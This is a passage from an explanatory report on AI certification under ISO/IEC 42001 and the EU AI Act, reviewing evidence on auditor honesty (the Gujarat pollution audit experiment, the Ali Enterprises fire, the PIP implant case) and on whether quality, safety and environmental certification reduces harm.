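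EN 18286 is a process standard that supports only the duty to have a quality management system, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it announces that "this standard changes everything". The Act sets separate requirements for the AI system itself, including accuracy and robustness, and the standards bodies are still working on other standards in the series, such as those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

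Delays to these standards have also delayed the law. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. It also lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, which the Act had allowed only for the very smallest.

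Even after those dates, many providers will not face an outside auditor. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessment, and other providers assess themselves. The clinics' assistant might fall under either date or neither, depending on whether it helps decide which patients need emergency care and whether it counts as a medical device. If the supplier puts it on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties will generally apply only once the supplier changes its design significantly. However, providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

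## Whether auditors report what they find

The auditor who visits the clinics' supplier may well see that a warning at the top of the screen protects nobody. But if she records a nonconformity, the certification body she works for could lose a customer, because the supplier chose it, pays it, and can switch to another when its certificate runs out.

Some invented figures illustrate how strong this pull can be. Suppose the next contract is worth €60,000 and a strict report raises the risk of losing it by 30 percentage points. Strictness then costs the certification body €18,000 on average. Suppose it would lose €1 million in damages and business if a falsely lenient report were exposed. A body that cared only about money would be strict if it thought the chance of exposure was above 1.8% (€18,000 divided by €1 million). Most auditors probably don't reason like this, but clients who want leniency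 can choose lenient firms, and their fees help those firms grow.

Reputation, accreditation and legal liability all work by giving auditors something to lose if they are caught misreporting. Repeat checks, in which someone else examines the same thing again, make them more likely to be caught. All of these measures have little effect if nobody ever learns the truth.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

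In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when these incentives change. They worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where plants with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly outside audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and sent its report to the regulator.

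The formal rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

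The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. Throughout 2009 and 2010, 233 randomly chosen plants came under new rules, which had four parts, while the other 240 carried on as before.

- *Assignment.* The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- *Pay.* A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
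- *Back-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- *A bonus for accuracy.* In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without telling those auditors beforehand that their readings might be checked. The approximate shares below are calculated from the published estimates for eight air and water pollutants.

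| | Auditors reported within the legal limit | Back-checks found within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Under the old rules, auditors put 73% of readings for airborne particles between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for these particles, and the back-checks found 59%. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor and a back-checker will sometimes disagree, but honest disagreement would not produce this pattern.

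Nine audit firms worked under both the old and new rules in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms signing up for the experiment. The firms already knew how to measure pollution, and they did it properly when the new rules rewarded them for it.

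About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution, even 0.13 standard deviations was nearly as large as the legal limit. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

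The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be chance. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also enlarge the estimate of the average reduction. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, though the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

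### From smokestacks to management systems

The auditors in Gujarat used an instrument to measure an outcome against a numerical legal standard, so a second person with the same instrument could show that the first report was false. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 usually judges whether a company's records and practices meet a requirement. Two auditors could honestly disagree about whether the supplier's warning counts as a remedy, so a bonus for agreeing with the second auditor might only lead auditors to guess each other's opinions.

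Back-checks could still cover the factual parts of such an audit. A second team could count the incident reports that the company closed without action, or send the assistant the same 1,000 patient messages and see whether doctors again judge about 20 of the answers dangerous. These checks would expose a false test result, but not a badly chosen limit.

The plants also cleaned up because a regulator could cut off their electricity. A certification body can refuse or withdraw a certificate, which matters much more to a company whose customers require one than to a company that wanted it for publicity. The law also required the plants to be audited, whereas a company that dislikes its assigned ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can usually give up certification. More truthful audits could therefore reduce the number of certified companies without making any AI system safer.

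The conflict of interest itself carries over. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors, but they believe that auditors in every market of this kind have poor incentives to tell the truth. In every such market they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

Reputation had helped a little even under the old rules. In *What Does Reputation Buy*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that some Gujarat auditors did good work in a mostly bad market. These auditors seemed to earn more, though the estimates are imprecise, and the regulator imposed fewer costly penalties on their clients. They suggest that a good reputation let such auditors shield selected clients from scrutiny. Auditors therefore have a reason to be accurate at least some of the time, but only where someone like the regulator can tell good auditors from bad ones.

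### Training, experience and payment in factory audits

Large brands often send auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what influences the number of violations these auditors record. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. In a later summary, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) list the circumstances in which auditors reported fewer violations:

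- the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit;
- the audit team had visited that supplier before;
- the team had less experience or less training;
- every member of the team was a man.

Auditors with more training in auditing found significantly more violations, but those with higher academic qualifications did not, according to *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), the researchers' summary of their work on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A doctorate in machine learning may likewise be less useful to an AI auditor than practice in choosing which records to pull, and the competence rules for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors will be more useful if they test for both.

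This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's in two ways. Nobody assigned the factory auditors at random, so a supplier that volunteers to pay for its own audit may have less to hide. Nobody went back to count the real violations either, so a short list could mean a lenient auditor or a good factory. But the pattern on payment agrees with the experiment, which makes leniency the more likely explanation.

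Training probably helps an auditor notice a blocked fire exit, while the way she is paid probably influences whether she reports it. In Gujarat, problems were easy to notice, but auditors had failed to report them. In the two disasters discussed next, critics mainly complain that auditors never noticed the danger.

### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. The Italian certifier RINA had given the factory an SA8000 certificate three weeks earlier, as Zaheer (2012) reported in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*. The factory's main and perhaps only customer was the German discount chain KiK, according to ECCHR, a human rights organisation that has campaigned on the case.

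SA8000 is a standard for working conditions. Zaheer describes the audit as a check of a company's policies, procedures and documents, meant to ensure a safe workplace. But the standard also sets requirements for the workplace itself, including health and safety, child labour and working hours, so an SA8000 auditor had to consider fire safety. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, by contrast, has no fixed list of dangers that every AI system must avoid.

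In September 2018, survivors' families, unions and campaign groups complained about RINA to the Italian contact point of the OECD, a government office that hears complaints about the conduct of multinational companies. According to OECD Watch, they alleged that RINA should have identified child labour, forced overtime and deficient fire systems, and should have demanded repairs before it issued the certificate. These claims are still allegations. Social Accountability Accreditation Services, a specialist accreditation body, had approved RINA to certify against the standard, but this accreditation did not prevent RINA from issuing the certificate.

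RINA did not accept responsibility. After months of mediation, it refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and required it to improve its audits, according to the complainants' account in Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. In December 2020 the contact point recommended that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture" to the families, Clean Clothes Campaign reported. Lawsuits to hold KiK liable in Germany and RINA liable in Italy also failed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan*.

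In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, which no audit could have been expected to prevent. But alarms and usable exits save lives however a fire starts, and if the factory's fire systems were as poor as the complaint alleges, they are unlikely to have become so in three weeks. An honest auditor might still have missed some of the alleged faults if its managers knew when she was coming, because they could have unlocked a door or sent children home for the day.

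### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. It acted as a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state appoints to assess products such as medical devices before they go on sale. In 2004 it also examined and approved the implants' design, which specified a medical gel made by NuSil.

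From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with an unauthorised gel. French health inspectors discovered this when they visited the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010. Because the implants could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation, the health ministry advised women to have the implants removed. French courts convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

#### What TÜV Rheinland had to check

EU law required TÜV Rheinland to inspect PIP periodically to confirm that the company followed its approved quality system, and allowed TÜV Rheinland to make unannounced visits and run tests. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland have no general duty to visit unannounced, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but that they must take all necessary steps once there are signs that a device may not comply (Wery 2017, *Dispositif médical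 non conforme*).

TÜV Rheinland's defence relies heavily on the first half of that ruling. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company says its role was to verify PIP's procedures, "not to test the final products", and that PIP systematically hid the evidence. Criminal courts agreed that PIP had defrauded the certifier too.

#### What its auditors missed

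France's highest court for civil cases, the Cour de cassation (2023), found that there were signs PIP was using an unauthorised gel. PIP's purchases of NuSil, the approved gel, fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought none, yet it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unauthorised gel from its computer records, but it had not invented any purchases of NuSil. Anyone who compared the amount of NuSil bought with the number of implants made could have seen that the implants must contain something else.

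TÜV Rheinland replied that this comparison was harder than it sounds, because an auditor would have had to pick the right gel out of many raw materials, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It argued that only a sign of trouble could justify such work, and that before late 2009 PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers'.

This is a fair warning against hindsight, but it is weakened because the auditors had already opened the purchase records and so didn't need a reason to. Auditors from the TÜV companies had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and they had reviewed PIP's purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009.

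The court also accepted that an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud. PIP's employees hid the unauthorised gel only when they learned an audit was coming. Phoning NuSil to ask how much gel it had delivered would also have revealed the problem.

Money may have played a part. According to the French medical journal Prescrire, the Cour de cassation also said that PIP was close to TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary, which combined auditing with handling the certification's finances. The Gujarat experiment removed this sort of arrangement, though the arrangement doesn't prove that anyone ignored the missing gel to keep a client.

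#### How the courts decided

The courts took a decade to settle whether the certifier was at fault. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court overturned that decision in July 2015, Medical Xpress reported in *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The Cour de cassation threw out the appeal ruling in October 2018. In 2021, three appeal courts reached different conclusions. The Aix-en-Provence court found against the certifier and accepted claims from 13,456 women, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It ordered the certifier to pay each woman €3,000, DW reported in *PIP breast implants* (2021), or about €40 million in total.

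On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation made final the finding in the Aix-en-Provence case that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. But the court set aside the order for damages because the appeal judges had held the certifier responsible for implants sold since April 2001, which was before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have revealed it. It sent that question to the appeal court in Lyon.

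Liability on this scale should worry any certifier, but it deters slowly. It came only after inspectors found the gel and thousands of women sued. Harm from an AI assistant may be harder to trace, since a patient who delayed calling an ambulance might never connect the delay with the assistant's certificate.

### Arrangements that make audits more truthful

The Gujarat researchers introduced their changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. There are still some clues about the individual changes, including some from the two disasters.

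*Independent assignment* prevents clients from choosing a friendly auditor. *Monitoring the Monitors* recommends a milder measure, rotating auditors to keep them from growing too close to long-term clients. Gujarat used to limit auditors to three consecutive years with a client, which is a form of rotation, but they still filed false reports because the next client was also free to choose its auditor. Assignment has a drawback when an auditor needs time to understand a client, such as a company that trains its own models. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may suit such cases.

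*Fixed pay from a common fund* has to cover the real cost of the work. Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little in Gujarat, since an auditor who expected no checks could have kept the extra money and still invented the readings. Auditors became more truthful even though their average pay rose by only 21,000 rupees, less than the roughly 26,000 rupees that the researchers estimate honest measurement added to an auditor's costs.

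Unannounced visits matter most when a company can hide the problem at short notice, as PIP did. Gujarat's auditors continued to book their visits in advance, and only the back-checkers came without warning. An AI auditor could do something similar remotely by sending questions to the assistant that patients actually use, without telling the supplier the date.

*Re-testing* has the most direct evidence. When the accuracy bonus began in 2010, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, although reported levels there had been falling. There was no similar rise at the other plants. This comparison wasn't randomised, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise. Auditors working under the old rules also reported more accurately after a back-check at one of their plants, which suggests that even an occasional check can make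 auditors more careful in other audits.

The full package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits, mostly from cleaner water and air, though the researchers call these figures tentative. They also warn that back-checkers might collude with auditors over a longer period.

For AI management systems, an accreditation body could collect the fees, assign the certification bodies and pay a second team to repeat a sample of their audits. Companies would need to volunteer for this arrangement unless a law or a large customer required it. They would also have to keep the audited version of each system available, because re-testing a newer version could not show whether the first auditor had told the truth.

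## Outcomes of quality and workplace safety certification

An accurate audit helps the clinics' patients only if the company that passes it goes on to make fewer mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for there to be much evidence of this. Older standards built on the same plan-do-check-act cycle have a longer record, and researchers have counted business closures, injuries and deaths at the organisations that adopted them. Software companies are a closer parallel because they count defects.

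### Business results after ISO 9001

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, half of which had adopted ISO 9001. They used 143,580 yearly company records to estimate how likely each company was to adopt the standard in a given year, based on its sales, payroll, wages, past injuries, industry, region and how dangerous its jobs were. They then paired each adopter with a non-adopter that had looked about equally likely to adopt, and compared how the two changed afterwards, a form of difference-in-differences.

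Sales, employment, payroll and average pay all grew faster at the adopters than at the matched companies. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

The most striking difference was in survival. Within the pairs, an adopter's odds of still being in business in 2003 were about 21 times those of its partner. This estimate relies on only 47 pairs in which at least one company closed, and its standard error is consistent with a ratio anywhere from about four to more than 100. Even a ratio of four seems too large to attribute to the quality standard alone. Owners who expect to close are unlikely to pay for a certificate, which would create the same gap even if the standard had no benefit. Levine and Toffel checked for this with credit ratings and payment records, and found that adopters and their partners had been in similar financial health. That rules out trouble that creditors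 could see, but owners often know their company is in trouble before creditors do.

The small fall in injuries is hard to interpret for a different reason. The pairs matched well on earlier growth in sales and employment, but less well on earlier injuries. From the third and fourth years before adoption to the last two years before it, the injury rate rose by roughly 16% at the adopters and fell by 4% at their partners. A second way of calculating the trend showed a much smaller gap, which could easily be due to chance. But if the adopters had just been through a couple of bad years, their rates would probably have dropped back without ISO 9001.

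Neither growth nor survival measures product quality, which is what ISO 9001 is about. A supplier can grow after certification because large customers buy only from certified suppliers, even if its products have not improved. Research on these standards has concentrated on economic outcomes. *The financial impact of ISO 9000 certification in the US* reports that companies' financial results improved more after their first certificate than those of comparison companies, although the size and timing of the improvement depended on which companies served as the comparison. The World Bank's *The Effects of Adopting International Standards on Firms' Performance* reviews the literature with particular attention to sales, profits, employment, wages, productivity and exports, but not to the number of faulty products.

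One reason may be that defects are hard to compare across companies. A leaking valve and a stale loaf are both defects, and each manufacturer decides what to record. Injuries are easier to compare because governments define them and require employers to report them.

### Injuries after OHSAS 18001

OHSAS 18001, published in 1999, was the main international standard for managing workplace safety until ISO 45001 replaced it. It required a company to identify hazards, assess the risks, and set up and measure controls, but it did not set a maximum number of injuries. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) reports that organisations held about 56,000 certificates worldwide in 2009.

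The best evidence in its favour comes from the United States. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) links confidential records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies to injury data that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces. Workplace-level data matter because a certificate may cover only one of a company's factories, and company-wide figures would then mostly describe the others.

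They found both a selection effect and a treatment effect. Workplaces that went on to certify already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After certification, total cases were about 20% lower than expected from the matched workplaces, and cases in which a worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties fell by 24%.

LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from a certification body, gives more detail about an earlier draft. Its guest, Martin Cottam, chaired the ISO committee on workplace safety. Cottam said that the records covered just over 1,300 certifications, and that a workplace's odds of certifying within two years fell by 21% with each additional injury or illness case. LRQA sells certificates and Cottam's committee writes the standard, so these figures deserve less weight than those in the published paper. Cottam also said that the estimates for the most severe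 cases were imprecise, which is more believable because it doesn't help him or LRQA.

Another weakness of the data is that employers fill in the survey themselves. The true fall is larger than 20% if certification led sites to record injuries more carefully, but smaller if it gave managers a target to protect and workers a reason not to report minor injuries.

### Results from other countries

The main contrary result comes from Denmark. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used official accident records from 2010 to 2018 to compare 805 workplaces that adopted a certified safety system with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was 14% lower than the others' two years before certification and 15% lower three years after, so the gap barely changed. The adopters' rate of all reportable accidents did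 not fall relative to the others' either.

Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations. Safer workplaces may have chosen to certify, or workplaces may have become safer while they prepared for certification. If the second explanation is right, the standard improved safety before the researchers began measuring it. But companies would have had to make nearly all their improvements more than two years before they were certified, which seems early.

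The Danish result also does not rule out a modest effect. A rough calculation from the published margins of error, treating the two estimates as independent, puts the change in severe accidents between a fall of 17% and a rise of 18%. A further fall of 20%, like the American one, is therefore unlikely, but a fall of 10% is quite possible.

*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2018) used a government survey of 5,147 organisations in Spain and found that the relationship between certification and accidents depended on the type of accident.

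| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Certified organisations had fewer minor and serious accidents but over ten times as many deaths, and only the difference in deaths was statistically significant. This doesn't show that certification causes deaths, because Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found that certification was more common in dangerous industries, the reverse of the American pattern. The figures also appear to be averages of each organisation's rate, so one death at a certified firm with ten employees would count as 100 deaths per 1,000 employees. About ten such deaths among the 1,898 certified organisations would account for the whole difference.

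Some of the firms counted as certified may also not have been. More than a third of the Spanish sample was recorded as holding OHSAS 18001, a surprisingly high share for a standard with about 56,000 certificates worldwide. The survey relied on interviews with managers, some of whom may have had another safety scheme in mind, and the researchers checked the answers against outside records only where they could.

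*The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023), an early study of the standard, matched 652 certified Korean factories with 652 uncertified ones of similar size. Certified factories scored higher on management's commitment to safety, on workers' participation and on how well safety fitted into daily business. The differences were small, at most 0.18 on a five-point scale, and the scores came from safety representatives, who were partly rating their own work.

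Joo and Baek found no significant difference in injuries or deaths, and suggest that some factories may hold the certificate mainly as a symbol. Their data are not enough to establish this. The certified factories averaged 0.24 injuries a year, about 27% fewer than the 0.33 at the other factories. This gap is bigger than the American estimate, but it could still be chance because most of the factories had fewer than 50 employees and very few injuries. Deaths were more frequent in the certified group, but the spread of the figures suggests that one factory accounted for nearly all of them. The survey also took place only once, so it can't show whether anything changed after certification.

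People often cite a much smaller comparison in Iran as evidence that certification fails. Ghahramani and Summala (2015), in *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury*, followed three certified and three uncertified companies from 1999 to 2009. Injuries fell sharply at one certified company and hardly changed at the other two, and the researchers found no reliable effect overall.

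Even the one success is doubtful. That company recorded 20.3 injuries per 100 employees in 1999, 18.5 in 2000 and 15.9 in 2001. It was certified in 2002, when the rate was 9.4, and by 2009 the rate was 3.0. Comparing average rates before and after certification therefore attributes to the certificate a decline that was already well under way. Preparation for the audit may explain some of the early fall, but so might other things the company was doing in those years. Ghahramani and Summala add that departments may have stopped reporting some injuries, perhaps deliberately, especially after certification.

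### South Africa's star ratings

Counting only injuries that are hard to hide avoids the problem of unreported sprains. Hedlund (2014), in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety*, did this for companies that South Africa's National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA) had audited and rated from one to five stars. Hedlund wrote to all 399 manufacturers rated between 1997 and 1999, asked how many deaths and permanently disabling injuries they had had, and got usable answers from 234. The table compares their answers with the number expected if they had matched the national rate for manufacturing.

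| Outcome | Expected | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 37.6 | 29 |
| Permanently disabling injuries | 419 | 107 |

The rated companies reported about a quarter of the expected disabling injuries, a difference far too large to be chance. Deaths were 23% below the expected number, but chance alone would produce a result at least that low about 9% of the time. Some companies had left out deaths in road accidents, and Hedlund estimates that correcting for this could raise the 9% to 16%.

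Hedlund thinks the NOSA system plausibly explains the lower injury rates, but acknowledges that the study had no control group. Companies with few stars were also less likely to return the form, which makes the average look better than it should. The gap between the two rows is also odd, because companies that really had prevented three-quarters of their disabling injuries would probably have prevented more of the deaths too. Hedlund suggests that the national statistics may be inaccurate, or that fatal accidents have different causes from other accidents.

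Companies with more stars tended to have fewer serious injuries, so Hedlund calls the rating a sound but imperfect predictor. Part of this link is built into the rating, because NOSA's auditors considered a company's injury record for the past year as well as scoring its safety programme. To earn five stars, a company needed at least 91% for its safety programme and no more than about one injury causing lost work per 100 workers a year. Only companies with no deaths could receive the elite award above five stars, so it means little that holders reported none when 5.9 were expected.

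Companies also had an incentive to hide bad injury records. While observing audits, Hedlund came across a safety officer who concealed the deaths of two contractors by letting the company's rating lapse until the deaths were more than a year old. In the survey, most companies said they could not hide a sensitive problem from a NOSA auditor. The companies that said they could hide one had worse attitudes to safety but not noticeably fewer stars.

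NOSA's requirements were also more concrete than those of ISO/IEC 42001. They included physical rules, such as a ban on stacking goods higher than three times the shortest side of the base. Any benefit may have come from such rules rather than from the policies and reviews.

### How many workers a study needs

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how rare the events are. Random variation in a count is roughly the square root of the expected number. If a group of factories would normally have 100 injuries, the total will often be ten higher or lower by chance, so a true fall of 20% is large enough to notice. If the group would normally have four deaths, the usual variation is two, and a fall of 20% is less than one death, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

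The table shows how much data a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall. The calculation assumes that researchers know the normal rate exactly and that events occur independently, so real studies need more data.

| Event | Usual number per 10,000 workers a year | Years of work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death (South African manufacturing) | 1.28 | 1.4 million |
| Permanently disabling injury (South African manufacturing) | 18.15 | 100,000 |
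| Injury causing lost time (the six Iranian companies) | 630 | 2,900 |

Hedlund's companies supplied about 293,000 years of work for the count of deaths, around a fifth of the number required in the table. A large enough study of deaths would have needed as many years of work as South Africa's whole manufacturing workforce does in one year. When a study of this size finds no clear effect on deaths, that is weak evidence that there is none.

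The Iranian companies recorded 998 injuries over nearly 16,000 years of work, which is plenty, but only three of the companies were certified. A new manager or a change in record-keeping at one of them could outweigh any effect of the certificate. A study therefore needs many organisations as well as many events. The American and Danish studies have both, so their disagreement matters more than the Iranian result.

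### Software process maturity

Software companies have long kept lists of the faults in their products, so researchers can measure product quality, which the ISO 9001 studies mostly leave out. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Capability Maturity Model with funding from the US Department of Defense, which wanted a way to judge its software suppliers. The model uses five levels to rate how an organisation develops software.

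1. *Initial.* Success depends on the efforts of individuals.
2. *Repeatable.* Teams plan their projects, track progress and control versions.
3. *Defined.* The organisation has a standard written process, which each project adapts.
4. *Managed.* The organisation measures its process and the quality of its products.
5. *Optimizing.* It uses these measurements to find the causes of defects and prevent them.

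Assessors reach a rating in much the same way as they decide on a certificate, by reading documents and interviewing staff. The rating model has grades, whereas a company either meets ISO/IEC 42001 or doesn't. An organisation must measure the quality of what it makes to reach the top two levels. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company largely decides whether to do this.

In *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (2000), Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter studied 30 software products from one large company. Products developed at higher maturity levels had fewer defects for their size. The extra procedures took time and effort, but the company saved more of both by having fewer defects to fix later.

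In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (2012), Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter analysed 7,545 defects from projects at a major software firm. Defects were less likely to be severe at higher levels of process improvement, which suggests that better procedures don't just catch the easy mistakes and leave the dangerous ones. The benefit was larger for big or complex systems, and smaller when the requirements were ambiguous or incomplete.

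These findings are more relevant to AI than a count of injured workers, but each study covers only one company, which was willing to open its records and may have taken its procedures unusually seriously. Nobody assigned projects to maturity levels at random. As a company matures over several years, its programmers also gain experience and better tools, which could reduce defects too. The 7,545 defects are also not all independent observations, because many came from the same projects and so shared managers and programmers.

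Ordinary software is also easier to repair than a trained model. A programmer can correct the faulty line and rerun the old tests, but retraining a model or changing its instructions may alter answers that were already good.

### When certification reduces failures

Certification seems most likely to help with failures that happen often. If a factory has ten injuries a year, its managers have ten chances to learn what causes them, and next year's count will give them some idea of whether the remedy worked. At the South African death rate, a factory with 100 workers would average one death about every 78 years, so its managers could hold every review on time for their whole careers and never have a death to learn from.

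People also have to be able to connect the harm with its cause. Hedlund recounts that a senior doctor in Johannesburg described workers dying of asbestosis at five-star companies. Asbestosis takes decades to appear, so a rating based on one year of injuries could not reflect it. Similarly, if a patient stopped trusting doctors after months of conversations with an assistant, that harm would be hard to find in the supplier's incident reports.

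Once people know the cause of a problem, the remedy matters more than the paperwork. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* combines 100 studies of safety measures and finds that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches do. For example, a guard on a saw protects even a worker who has forgotten the training. A management system doesn't install the guard, but it may lead someone to check which saws lack one. In the clinics' example, the separate check for serious symptoms worked like an engineering control, while the on-screen warning relied on patients to protect themselves.

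These conditions are inferred from studies that were mostly designed to test something else. More direct evidence on where certification works is mixed. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* studied a scheme that pays companies as they progress. It found some evidence of fewer injuries, but only among certain kinds of firm, and the result depended on the type of injury and the length of follow-up. Dividing the data in so many ways will produce some effects by chance.

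Lo and colleagues studied 211 American manufacturers with OHSAS 18001 certification and found that safety improved more where operations were complex and tightly coupled, with little slack between steps. This contradicts the theory that accidents in such systems are inevitable whatever managers do, and it is a more serious challenge to the idea that certification suits only simple problems. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter likewise found larger benefits in complex software.

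Complexity therefore does not prevent certification from having an effect, and may even give a management system more to correct. But Lo and colleagues judged complexity by research spending and how much labour a firm used, and coupling by its inventories and the volatility of its business. They did not measure a different kind of complexity, which is how hard it is to explain a failure. A firm can score high on all of their measures and still know exactly why a worker caught a hand in a press, whereas engineers often can't explain why a language model gave one patient good advice and another bad advice.

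The finding about ambiguous requirements may matter more for elicited values. Doctors mostly agree on which answers are dangerous and can count them, but the clinics' supplier would have to define "unkind" before anyone could count unkind answers.

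## Outcomes of environmental certification

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard that ISO launched in 1996, lets a company decide what it will improve and by how much. This makes it a close parallel to standards that let a company choose its own values. It is also old enough that researchers have compared pollution from certified and uncertified factories over many years.

### Objectives without limits

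ISO 14001 follows the same plan-do-check-act cycle as ISO/IEC 42001, applied to a site's most environmentally harmful activities. Blackman (2011), in *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?*, points out that the site does not have to meet hard performance targets. It is supposed to obey local environmental law, but Blackman adds that how strict this requirement is in practice varies between and within countries.

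A hypothetical paint factory that releases 100 tonnes of solvent vapour a year could aim to cut that to 60 tonnes or to 99, and an auditor could certify it either way. The factory can't leave the vapour out of its plans if the vapour is one of its main effects on the environment, but the company itself judges which effects are significant. The Pacific Institute, an American research organisation, warned that companies can follow the standard's procedures and still be major polluters.

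IEEE 7000 similarly lets a project team set its own thresholds. Environmental objectives are easier to check than most elicited values, however, because an outsider can measure tonnes of vapour and compare them across factories. If self-chosen objectives do little to reduce pollution, they are unlikely to do more to improve something as hard to measure as an assistant's kindness.

### What 94 papers reported

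The published research looks favourable at first. *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) reviews 94 papers, selected for relevance and rigour from 2,796 published between 1996 and 2015. The table shows how many of the 94 covered each outcome and how many of those found a significant benefit.

| Outcome | Papers | Found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | 14 | 100% |
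| Energy and resource use | 13 | 92% |
| Image and relations with stakeholders | 22 | 91% |
| Waste | 19 | 84% |
| Environmental performance in general | 14 | 71% |
| Air pollution | 16 | 63% |
| Water pollution | 6 | 33% |

But Boiral and colleagues warn that many of the papers used similar methods, which tend to produce "quite predictable and optimistic results". In 81% of the papers, the evidence on environmental effects was based on opinion, and only 14% used databases such as the US government's register of toxic releases. Among the papers that clearly identified their respondents, about three-quarters had asked environmental managers, who are often responsible for the system they were judging. Only 17% of the papers dealt with the risk that people would give flattering answers.

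The results are weakest for air and water pollution, which official registers often record. Managers' opinions being too favourable would explain this pattern, but certification may also affect waste more than water pollution. The percentages count every paper equally, whether it covered 40 sites or 4,000. They also provide little information about China, which had 35% of the world's certificates in 2013 but featured in only 11% of the papers.

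### Measured pollution and compliance

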